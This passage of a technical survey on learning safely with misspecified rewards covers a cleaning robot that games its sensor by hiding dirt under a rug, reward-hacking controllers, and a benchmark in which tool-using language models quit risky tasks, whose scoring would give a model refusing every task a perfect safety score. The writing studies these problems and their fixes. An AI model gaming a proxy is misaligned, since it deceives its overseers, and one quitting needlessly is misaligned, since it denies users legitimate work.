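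The average reward per attempt fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the drop as intentional, because most of the standard learner's reward came from the traps. But the goal alone was worth 10 points, so with an average of 1.2, the cautious agent probably seldom reached it. An agent that never moved would have had no trap visits, so the number of visits is a poor measure of success by itself.

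The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates disagree most. The alarm payoff violates this assumption. The alarm rates of A and B are exact, so every estimate would agree and the controller would choose B with zero uncertainty.

The formula also raises the score of uncertain actions when their estimated value is negative. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score when the estimated value is positive, but dividing a negative value by a number above 1 moves it closer to zero. Suppose two actions both have an estimated value of −10. The estimates agree about the first, so its divisor is 1, but they disagree enough about the second to make its divisor 5. The scores are −10 and −2, so the learner prefers the action it knows less about. A designer who represents disasters by large negative rewards would therefore have to change the formula.

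### Forbidding known tricks

Designers who know how a learner might cheat can penalise those behaviours directly. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counted the squares that looked clean, while the true reward counted the pieces of dirt that reached the bin.

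The robot trained on the sensor alone covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended an attempt while it still had dirt. The new policy never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. Both policies scored 23 on the sensor, so a learner with only that score could not distinguish them.

In this small world, the penalised behaviours account for the whole gap between the proxy and the goal:

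$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{pieces delivered} + \text{penalised events}.$$

The first robot's count was 2 = 0 + 2. The second robot was still holding a piece when time ran out, so its count was 3 = 2 + 1. If the designers enforced a strict limit of $K$ penalised events, the number of pieces delivered would be at least the proxy gain minus $K$ in every attempt. Osei used a fixed penalty, which discourages these events but doesn't limit their number.

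The equation holds because the robot has only two ways to cheat and the penalty covers both. The robot also needed examples of dirt being taken to the bin. Osei supplied 20, which made up half of the data in every training step. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the first robot even though the penalty still applied. Osei also trained and tested the robot on a single room layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

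*Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. At the plant, a rule against disconnecting the siren would still let the controller clamp the pipe or choose B. A rule against B would solve the problem, but designers would write it only if they already knew that B was dangerous.

### Declining to act

A learner that can't tell whether an action is safe might do better not to act. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner can abstain for a payoff of 0 or commit and risk an unlimited loss. Committing has a positive payoff in one completely familiar situation, the origin, and its payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

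The two impossibility theorems show that a learner without outside help needs caution, and that caution isn't enough if every situation is too unfamiliar. Committing only with some fixed probability, or waiting a fixed number of rounds first, doesn't count as caution, because the expected regret can still be infinite.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where a mistake is affordable:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of $\ln T$ and abstains everywhere outside it.
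2. It divides the region into small cubes, narrow enough that the payoff hardly varies within any of them.
3. In each cube, it records the average payoff from committing and adds an allowance for noise and for variation within the cube.
4. It commits as long as this optimistic estimate is not negative, and once the estimate is negative it abstains in that cube for good.

For a run of a million rounds, the radius is about 14. With $L = 1$, the learner can lose at most about 14 units in any round, which is small compared with what it can gain over the whole run.

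If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and have $n$ dimensions, expected regret grows no faster than

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\,\Pr(\text{distance} \ge \ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the payoffs. The first part is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is the price of abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

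The algorithm's regret bound may improve on always abstaining only in very long runs. Always abstaining has a regret of at most $T$ over $T$ rounds. Even with one dimension, $L + \sigma^2 = 1$ and other constants ignored, the first part of the bound exceeds $T$ until the run is about 25 million rounds long. The bound is weaker still with more dimensions. The algorithm also has to be given the amount of noise, the distance of each situation from the origin, and $L$.

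The trusted region grows with the length of the run, which is a problem when harm is irreparable. Suppose $L$ is 1 and a learner loses almost 10 by committing in a situation 10 units away. A learner that plans for 10,000 rounds has a radius of 9.2 and doesn't commit there. With 100,000 rounds ahead, the radius is 11.5 and the learner commits, because the loss is now small compared with the possible gains. But if the loss stands for a destroyed plant, there are no later gains to make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed $T$, and they suggest studying traps that a learner can never leave.

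The learner also depends on payoffs that are correct on average. The payoffs it sees are noisy, but the noise averages out to zero, so it can learn the true value from enough trials. More trials would not help if the payoff itself were false. For example, if the plant's controller used the alarm payoff, which is always 0 or 1, no cube could have a negative average, so the controller would commit everywhere in the trusted region, however dangerous that was.

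### Letting language models quit

A learner can also use judgement, instead of a calculated distance, to decide when to abstain. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that use software tools would stop when a task became too risky. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, smart locks, medical records and traffic controls. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. In one illustration, the user asks the model to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

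Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second let the model quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain cases, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

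Offering only the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The precise instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results differed greatly between models, four of which are shown here.

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, precise instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
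| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained only 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, so the average loss in helpfulness across all twelve was 0.03. The models that responded most to the instructions therefore also lost more helpfulness, though much less than they gained in safety.

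Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that helpfulness fell so little because the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Without the quitting instructions, most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness. The scoring rules also favour quitting. Any attempt without a risky tool call earns the full 3 points for safety, so a model that refused every task would have had a perfect safety score.

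The study used only one benchmark, and its tasks all have a hidden risk, so it can't show how often these models would abandon ordinary work for no reason. Bonagiri and colleagues note that quitting is a crude response, and that a better agent might ask the user a question and then carry on. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the experiment didn't test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the emphasis on safety. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

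Stopping also has to be safe. A model that declines to send Bitcoin leaves the money where it was, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Plaut therefore describes abstaining more generally as switching to a fallback policy that people know to be safe. At the plant, this could be a tested shutdown procedure or setting A.

### Where the necessary knowledge comes from

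Plaut illustrates why a learner needs some outside knowledge with the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and one day finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, since all three are consistent with everything the robot saw in training. As with Heaven and Hell, more careful reasoning about the same data can't show which is true.

The methods in this section work around that gap with knowledge people already had. The operators' record supplies a trusted policy, Osei's penalty a known constraint, and the option to abstain a safe default. Early stopping needs a limit on how wrong the proxy is, and discounting needs a reason to believe that uncertainty shows where the proxy is wrong. A learner can't use a misleading payoff to check any of this. Several of these methods would keep the plant's controller on A, but only if someone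 had already established that A was the safe setting.

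## Learning from a mentor instead of from the payoff

The plant's engineer already knows that A is the safe setting, so the controller could ask. A single question even solves "Heaven or Hell", because the learner finds out which action the mentor would take before making an irreversible choice. Long runs are harder, since the learner keeps meeting new situations and the mentor has time to help with only some of them. In their 2025 conference paper, Plaut and colleagues work out when such a learner can be nearly as safe as its mentor. Their 2026 journal paper extends the result to learners that must also earn a high reward.

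### What the learner sees

In each round, the learner sees a situation $x_t$, described by $n$ numbers such as gauge readings. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The chance $\mu_t(x,y)$ of surviving action $y$ in situation $x$ can change from round to round, and both this chance and the next situation can depend on what has happened so far. The learner never observes the survival chances or any other payoff.

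As the planned number of rounds $T$ grows, the learner's total regret relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help must both go to zero. Either goal is easy on its own, because the learner can meet the first by always asking and the second by never asking.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but their chance of survival must stay above some minimum in every round, or the logarithms in the regret could become infinite. Plaut and colleagues argue that the mentor in a high-stakes application should almost always be safe. They suggest that if nobody can play that role, people should perhaps avoid the application.

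### Local generalization

A learner rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for similar situations, and they call the assumption local generalization. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$ and every round $t$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

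Both survival chances on the left are for situation $x$, the first if the learner takes the action the mentor would take there, and the second if it takes the action the mentor would take in $x'$. If $L$ is 1 and the situations are 0.001 apart, using the mentor's action for $x'$ in $x$ changes the survival chance by at most 0.001.

The paper's example is a doctor who reads X-rays. If a 3 mm spot is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too.

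The assumption allows danger to rise suddenly, as long as it rises about equally for both actions. But the two actions must be almost equally safe near any point where the mentor switches between them. Suppose the engineer uses setting B below 50 degrees and setting A above. A learner at 50.01 degrees might copy B from the engineer's answer at 49.99 degrees. If B were much more dangerous than A immediately above 50 degrees, no value of $L$ would be large enough.

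A different measure of distance can sometimes fix this. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the images would place spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner only needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its record, without having to construct this description or know $L$. Even that is a demanding requirement for a real system.

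Plaut and colleagues prove that without the local generalization assumption, a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe with few queries to the mentor, even if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn.

### A world in which advice doesn't carry over

Local generalization alone is not enough either. The conference paper proves this by constructing a world in which every answer is useful only in a small neighbourhood.

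Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The interval is made up of $f$ equal sections, and in each section a coin flip determines which of two actions is right. The right action always survives. The wrong action is also perfectly safe at the edges of the section, but its survival chance falls towards the middle, where it reaches $1 - L/(2f)$. On average over the section, choosing wrongly costs

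$$\frac{L}{4f} .$$

Both actions are safe at the edges, so the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The coin flips are independent, so the learner can't use an answer in one section to infer the right action in another.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 rounds and 10,000 sections, and $L$ is 1. A wrong choice then lowers the survival chance by 1/40,000 on average. A learner that never asks has to guess, and it guesses wrongly in about 500,000 rounds. Its chance of surviving the whole run is about

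$$e^{-500{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-12.5},$$

or 1 in 270,000. The mentor would certainly survive.

The proof only works if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With only 100 sections, the learner could ask once in each and know everything. With a million sections, a wrong choice would do so little harm that even a learner that never asked would have an 88% chance of surviving. The worst case for the learner has more sections than the learner has queries, but far fewer sections than rounds.

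The next table shows what happens in a million rounds if there are twice as many sections as queries. The calculation assumes, in the learner's favor, that every query falls in a different section and that the learner has all the answers from the start.

| Queries | Sections | Average cost of a wrong choice | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1/8,000 | about $e^{-31}$ |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1/80,000 | 4% |
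| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1/800,000 | 73% |

For a learner that makes at most $Q$ queries on average, Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least proportional to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}} .$$

If the share of rounds with a query goes to zero, $T/Q$ and the regret grow without limit. In the worst case, the learner's chance of survival therefore goes to zero, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. This result describes very long runs, and the table shows that a learner that asks in 10% of a million rounds can still have a fair chance of survival.

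### Policies simple enough to learn

The mentor in this construction follows thousands of unrelated coin flips, so the learner has no pattern to find. A real engineer's choices probably have more structure. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is not too rich. They measure richness in two standard ways.

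Suppose a learner guesses the mentor's action in every round and then sees the answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of situations can force on the best possible learner. If there are 1,024 candidate policies, a learner can always guess what the majority of the remaining candidates would do, then discard those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is at most 10.

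Some simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. For example, suppose the engineer uses B below some temperature and A above it, but the controller doesn't know where the switch is. An opponent who chooses the temperatures can always pick one between the highest temperature known to call for B and the lowest known to call for A, and so force another mistake.

By the other measure, the VC dimension, this class is as simple as possible. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. At any single temperature, some policies in the class pick A and others pick B. At two temperatures, no policy in the class picks A at the lower one and B at the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1.

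A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated. The formal condition, called smoothness, is that no set of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution, such as a uniform one. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the next temperature has at most a 1% chance of falling in any given 0.1% of the scale, so an opponent can't keep placing temperatures in the shrinking gap around the switch.

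Ordinary online learning, without catastrophes, is possible under the same conditions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a learner that can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless can also learn it when they are catastrophic, provided it has a mentor and local generalization. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an opponent can choose the situations freely.

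### The algorithm

The algorithm adds a request for help to an ordinary online learner. In the version from the second paper, each round goes as follows:

1. The online learner proposes an action. It has a weight for every candidate policy, and it proposes each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. The algorithm searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
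3. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, or there is none, the algorithm queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, the algorithm also asks the mentor for the sake of learning. Every candidate policy that would have answered differently then loses about 63% of its weight relative to the others.

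The search in step 2 covers only situations in which the mentor took the same action. If the mentor chose A in an almost identical situation, that is no reason for the learner to choose B. The learner therefore never takes an action on its own unless the mentor has already taken that action in a similar situation.

The random queries in step 5 catch errors that the distance check would miss. Near a temperature where the engineer switches settings, the record contains both A and B within a distance of $\varepsilon$. Both settings then count as familiar, so without random queries the controller could keep choosing the wrong one for the rest of the run.

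### Why the total regret goes to zero

When the learner acts on a wrong proposal, the mentor has taken that action in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away. By local generalization, the mistake lowers the payoff by at most $L\varepsilon$.

The number of mistakes depends on how often the learner gets feedback. Suppose the Littlestone dimension is $d$, so that a good learner would make at most $d$ mistakes if it saw the mentor's answer in every round. If it instead makes $k$ random queries over $T$ rounds, it gets an answer only once in $T/k$ rounds on average and can repeat the same mistake until then. The expected number of mistakes is then at most $dT/k$. Summed over the run, the learner's payoffs fall short of the mentor's by at most

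$$L\varepsilon \cdot \frac{dT}{k} .$$

Plaut and colleagues choose $k = T^{3/4}$ and $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$ for a situation described by a single number. The table shows the result for $L = 1$ and $d = 1$.

| Rounds | Random queries | Mistakes (at most) | Cost per mistake (at most) | Total regret (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
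| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The number of mistakes grows with the length of the run. If each mistake added a fixed amount to the regret, the regret would grow too, as it does in ordinary online learning. Here the amount added by each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises, so the regret is subconstant. For smooth situations and a class with VC dimension $d$, the calculation is similar, except that the factor $d$ becomes roughly $d\log k + 1/\sigma$.

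A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes less harmful but makes more situations count as unfamiliar. On a scale from 0 to 1, a record with an answer every 0.001 needs about 1,000 answers for each action. Queries about unfamiliar situations can also be less than $\varepsilon$ apart. If the learner proposes B in a situation right next to one where the recorded answer is A, it has to ask again, and the answer may be A again. This happens only when the proposal was wrong, so the limit on mistakes also limits these extra queries.

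The algorithm has to know $T$ in advance to choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Plaut and colleagues point out that a standard method removes this requirement. The learner plans for a short phase, then restarts with a phase twice as long, and so on. But the total risk doesn't go to zero, because later phases can't undo earlier risk. In the one-dimensional example, the bounds for all phases add up to about six times the bound for the first phase. Designers who don't know how long a plant will run should therefore start with a long first phase.

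### The cost of more dimensions

A plant has many gauges, and each one adds a dimension to the situation. Covering an $n$-dimensional space with answers at a spacing of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-n}$ of them, so the number explodes as $n$ grows. The second paper balances the different kinds of query by setting $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its bounds are

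$$\text{queries} \lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}} .$$

For a million rounds, this gives the following figures.

| Dimensions | Distance that counts as familiar | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

With one round per hour, the engineer would answer less than one question a day in one dimension and about 13 a day in ten dimensions. With 100 gauges, the learner would ask a question in 93% of rounds, according to the formula. The regret bound also becomes almost useless, since a bound of 0.53 allows the learner to be much less safe than the mentor.

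The share of rounds with a query and the regret bound both shrink very slowly as the number of rounds $T$ grows, at a rate of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Reducing them to 1% takes a hundred million rounds in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten.

In ten dimensions, the constants in the conference paper's proof also multiply the number of unfamiliar situations by more than 1,000, so for a million rounds the proof doesn't rule out a query in every round. These are upper limits, and a controller whose gauges usually move together might need far fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to build its whole record by asking.

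The conference paper's bounds allow more queries in exchange for greater safety. In one dimension, its bounds for a million rounds are about 100,000 queries and a regret of 0.01, compared with 32,000 and 0.03 in the second paper. The conference paper's approach might be better for a plant whose engineer is willing to answer more queries.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. A class such as "use B below some temperature" contains infinitely many policies, so the algorithm approximates them with a finite selection. For a VC dimension of $d$, the selection can contain up to $(41T)^d$ policies, which is about $10^{76}$ for $d = 10$ and a million rounds. In a research agenda that covers both papers, Plaut says that the algorithm is meant as conceptual support for the general approach of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, not for deployment.

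### One run, every payoff

The learner in these papers never sees a payoff. Its actions depend only on the situations and the mentor's answers, so changing the payoff function while keeping these fixed would not change what it does. The regret bound therefore applies to a single run under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization with the same $L$. The payoff could be the chance of survival, the chance of a quiet round or the plant's output on a scale from 0 to 1.

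This removes the usual route to reward hacking, because the learner has no score for its actions that could be wrong.

The online learner tries to agree with the mentor, which is still only a proxy for safety. If the mentor makes mistakes, the learner will copy them. But the learner does best on this measure by doing exactly what the mentor does. More optimisation can't push it past that point into behaviour that nobody has tried, as it could with the flow meter that read highest when a pipe burst.

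The drawback is that the learner has no guarantee of ever doing better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 2019 algorithm by Kosoy that can outperform its mentor in the long run. It requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. It also assumes a finite number of states and a finite number of hypotheses about the world, one of which is true.

### High reward when moves can't be undone

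So far, the regret has left out the later effects of the learner's actions, such as the harm from skipping maintenance. The second paper includes them by comparing the learner and the mentor along separate paths from the same starting state. The learner's regret is the difference between their expected total rewards, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each round. The learner doesn't observe these rewards either.

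Local generalization must now also hold for what happens next. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states must be almost the same as if it had taken the action the mentor would take in the current state.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's regret in the earlier model is at most $R$ under every admissible payoff, then its regret in this model is at most

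$$(T+1)\,R .$$

The proof splits the lost reward into two parts by asking what the mentor would earn in the learner's states:

- state-based regret is how much more the mentor earns in their own states than they would in the learner's;
- action-based regret is how much more the mentor would earn in the learner's states than the learner does.

If the reward satisfies local generalization, we can treat it as the payoff in the earlier model, so the action-based part is at most $R$.

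For the state-based part, the proof uses payoffs that describe where actions lead. For any set of states and any later round, the payoff of an action is the probability of being in that set in that round if the learner takes the action now and the mentor takes over afterwards. Whenever the learner departs from the mentor's choice, this probability changes by the difference between the payoffs of their two actions. Over all rounds, these changes add up to the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chance of being in the set. The gap is therefore at most $R$ for every set and every round. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, worse states lower the learner's expected reward by at most $R$ per round, or $TR$ over the run.

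The learner has no access to these sets and rounds while it acts. The argument works only because the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff at once, which would not hold if the learner had tuned its behaviour to one payoff.

With the bound on $R$ from the earlier model, the regret grows at most as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is sublinear. Over a million rounds, this limits the loss to about 32,000 out of a possible million units of reward in one dimension, and about 530,000 in ten. The guarantee therefore means little in ten dimensions until the run is far longer.

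The same argument gives a stronger guarantee for safety than for reward. If the set consists of all states in which the plant is still standing, the controller's chance of ending in it is at most $R$ below the engineer's, and $R$ goes to zero as runs get longer. A controller that kept skipping vital maintenance would violate this bound, because its plant would be less likely to survive than the engineer's.

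A safe controller can still earn a low reward. One that permanently shut the plant down would be safe but produce nothing. The theorem applies to algorithms that can match the mentor under every admissible payoff, and this controller can't match the mentor when the payoff is output.

Earlier work on asking for help in worlds with irreversible moves assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about all of them. Its regret bounds grew in proportion to the number of states. Plaut and colleagues say theirs may be the first formal proof that a learner can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

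The smoothness condition is more restrictive here than before. When a machine's next state follows exactly from its current state and the chosen action, all the probability lies on one state, so such a machine can't be smooth if it has infinitely many possible states. The theorem then applies only if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even the simple rule of switching at an unknown temperature.

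### The controller and the engineer

Suppose the engineer at the plant always chooses A, and the controller starts with two equally weighted candidate policies, "always A" and "always B". The situation is a single gauge reading between 0 and 1, and the planned run is a million rounds. The alarm still sounds, but the controller doesn't use it.

In the first round, the record is empty, so the controller has to ask the engineer regardless of what it was going to propose, and the engineer shows A. From then on, the controller can choose A by itself at similar readings, but never B, because the record contains no round in which the engineer chose B. Whenever it proposes B, it has to ask, and the engineer shows A again.

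The controller makes a random query about once every 32 rounds, and each one reduces the weight of "always B". It makes about 30 unnecessary queries before proposals of B almost stop, and at most about 1,000 more as it encounters new gauge readings. Over the whole run, it makes about 32,000 random queries.

The controller takes the engineer's action in every round, so its regret is zero. Its chance of surviving the first 1,000 rounds is therefore 99.9%, compared with 37% for the controller that learned from alarms. It also sets off more alarms, but the algorithm doesn't respond to them.

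Even A has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the full million rounds. The controller has the same chance, since the guarantee is limited to the level of safety the engineer can provide.

Local generalization holds here for every payoff, because the engineer's action is the same everywhere. It becomes a real restriction if the right setting depends on temperature, so that the engineer uses B below some point on a scale from 0 to 1 and A above it. For this kind of policy, an appendix to the conference paper has a second algorithm, which works even if an opponent chooses the temperatures:

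1. The controller divides the scale into 10,000 intervals and asks the engineer the first time the temperature falls in each one.
2. It reuses the answer for later temperatures in the same interval.
3. After 100 rounds in an interval, it splits the interval in half, and it asks again in any half that doesn't yet have an answer.

The controller can get wrong advice only from the interval around the switching point, and that interval shrinks as the controller uses it more. Over a million rounds, the controller makes at most 50,000 queries and the total regret is at most $0.04L$. With $L = 1$, the controller adds at most about 4 percentage points to the engineer's risk.

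That figure relies on the two settings being almost equally safe near the switching point. If B instead has a risk of 1 in 1,000 immediately above that point, a mistake there adds about 0.001 to the risk of disaster, however narrow the interval is. If the temperatures are spread evenly over the scale, about 100 of the million rounds fall in the interval around the switching point. Even if the controller chose wrongly in all of them, the added risk would be at most about 10%. But if the wrong setting destroyed the plant at once, a single mistake in that interval would cause a disaster.

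## What outside guidance depends on

The controller that copies the plant's engineer survives 1,000 rounds 99.9% of the time because the engineer knows that A is safe, the controller can measure exactly how unfamiliar each gauge reading is, and its program makes it ask the engineer whenever a reading is new. In practice, the mentor may be wrong, and the learner may fail to detect that a situation is new or may have no reason to ask.

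### A mentor who watches the same alarms

Suppose the designers replace the retired engineer with a supervisor who judges the two settings only by their alarms. The supervisor always chooses B, and the controller copies that choice. The controller's regret is zero, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%, the same as if it had learned from the alarms directly. This meets every condition of the theorem by Plaut and colleagues. They require the mentor's survival chance to stay above some minimum, and B's is 0.999 in every round. Their guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it doesn't rule out an error that both the mentor and the learner make.

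A learner may follow a bad mentor even when it can see the damage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit a set of locations in the right order. During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent followed that partner too and collected one penalty after another. It could observe its past rewards, but its training had not taught it to stop following a bad partner.

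### A safe mentor who is not optimal

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a learner can do better than a mentor who is safe but often makes poor choices. In each round, the learner either acts or delegates, which means that the mentor acts and the learner observes the action. The mentor has to meet two requirements in every state:

- they never enter a trap, which is a mistake that permanently lowers what the learner can earn;
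- they take the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

The learner knows the reward of every state, but not how its actions change the state. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's habits.

1. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for that hypothesis.
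2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take this action here under even one of them, the learner delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become too low.

Suppose A carries no risk, and the plant has a third setting, C, which is just as safe and produces more. The engineer uses C in one round out of ten. Once the controller has seen the engineer choose C, it can rule out every hypothesis under which the engineer never chooses C. It can then use C in every round and earn more than the engineer.

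For a learner that plans about $H$ rounds ahead, total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives a regret of 32,000 and 32 delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, three actions and a mentor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 30 million rounds, even under favourable assumptions about everything else. Plaut and colleagues say that the Bayesian calculation is also intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses.

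Kosoy's definition of a trap also fits the original plant badly. Even A causes a catastrophe there once in a million rounds, so the plant is certain to fail eventually. The average reward over an endless run is therefore zero whatever the controller does, so B can't lower it and doesn't count as a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the finite list. Their agent can consider every computable model of the world. It takes the models it finds most probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

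Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. In each round, it draws one possible world and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

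Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, the proof imagines a second world that is identical to the real one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the second stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ as probable as the first. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the second world in mind. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

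$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world.

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it beforehand. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w$ is 0.01, $c_E$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.95, the formula gives 50, which is no limit. To bring it down to 1%, $\beta$ must be 0.99999. If the mentor first runs the plant for a while and the agent's observations raise $w$ to 0.9, a $\beta$ of 0.9991 is enough.

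The agent requires far too much computation to build unless its set of world-models is very simple. The results about reward also hold only in the limit, and they don't indicate how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

| Design | What the mentor must do | What the learner can achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | be as safe as the learner should be | nearly the mentor's safety and reward | many queries if situations are complex |
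| Delegating | avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | nearly the best possible reward | finitely many states and hypotheses |
| Pessimistic planning | avoid the catastrophe in question | at least the mentor's reward, eventually | intractable computation |

Delegating and pessimistic planning both use a reward, while copying does not. The mentor's behaviour shows which actions are acceptable, and the learner picks the most rewarding of them. This can bring the original problem back. Suppose the engineer uses B once in 10,000 rounds to flush the pipes, which raises the engineer's risk per round only from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million. A controller that concludes B is acceptable and maximises quiet rounds would use B all the time, and its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds would fall to 37%.

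Kosoy's guarantee excludes such an engineer if B counts as a trap. For the pessimistic agent, using B would no longer be unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter show that their agent can depart from its mentor to get more reward. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up taking the higher-reward action more than half the time, which is an improvement if the reward is right.

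### Correcting a biased expert

If a mentor's errors follow a pattern, the learner may be able to correct them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. The paper's learner chooses which expert to ask and decides in advance how it will adjust the answer, depending on how far the answer differs from its own prediction. It then sees the true outcome and improves the adjustment. Over $T$ rounds, it falls short of the best strategy of this kind by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{T}\log T$. On four test datasets, it performed better than seven methods that use the experts' answers unchanged.

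A plant could use this method for quantities it can measure afterwards. If the engineer always overestimates the next day's pressure by two bar, the gauge will show the error and the controller can subtract two. But a controller never observes the probability of a catastrophe. If the engineer believes B's risk is 1 in a million, 999 rounds out of 1,000 will seem consistent with that estimate. A shortfall that grows as $\sqrt{T}\log T$ is also acceptable only if the errors can be repaired.

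### Showing an action and rating an outcome

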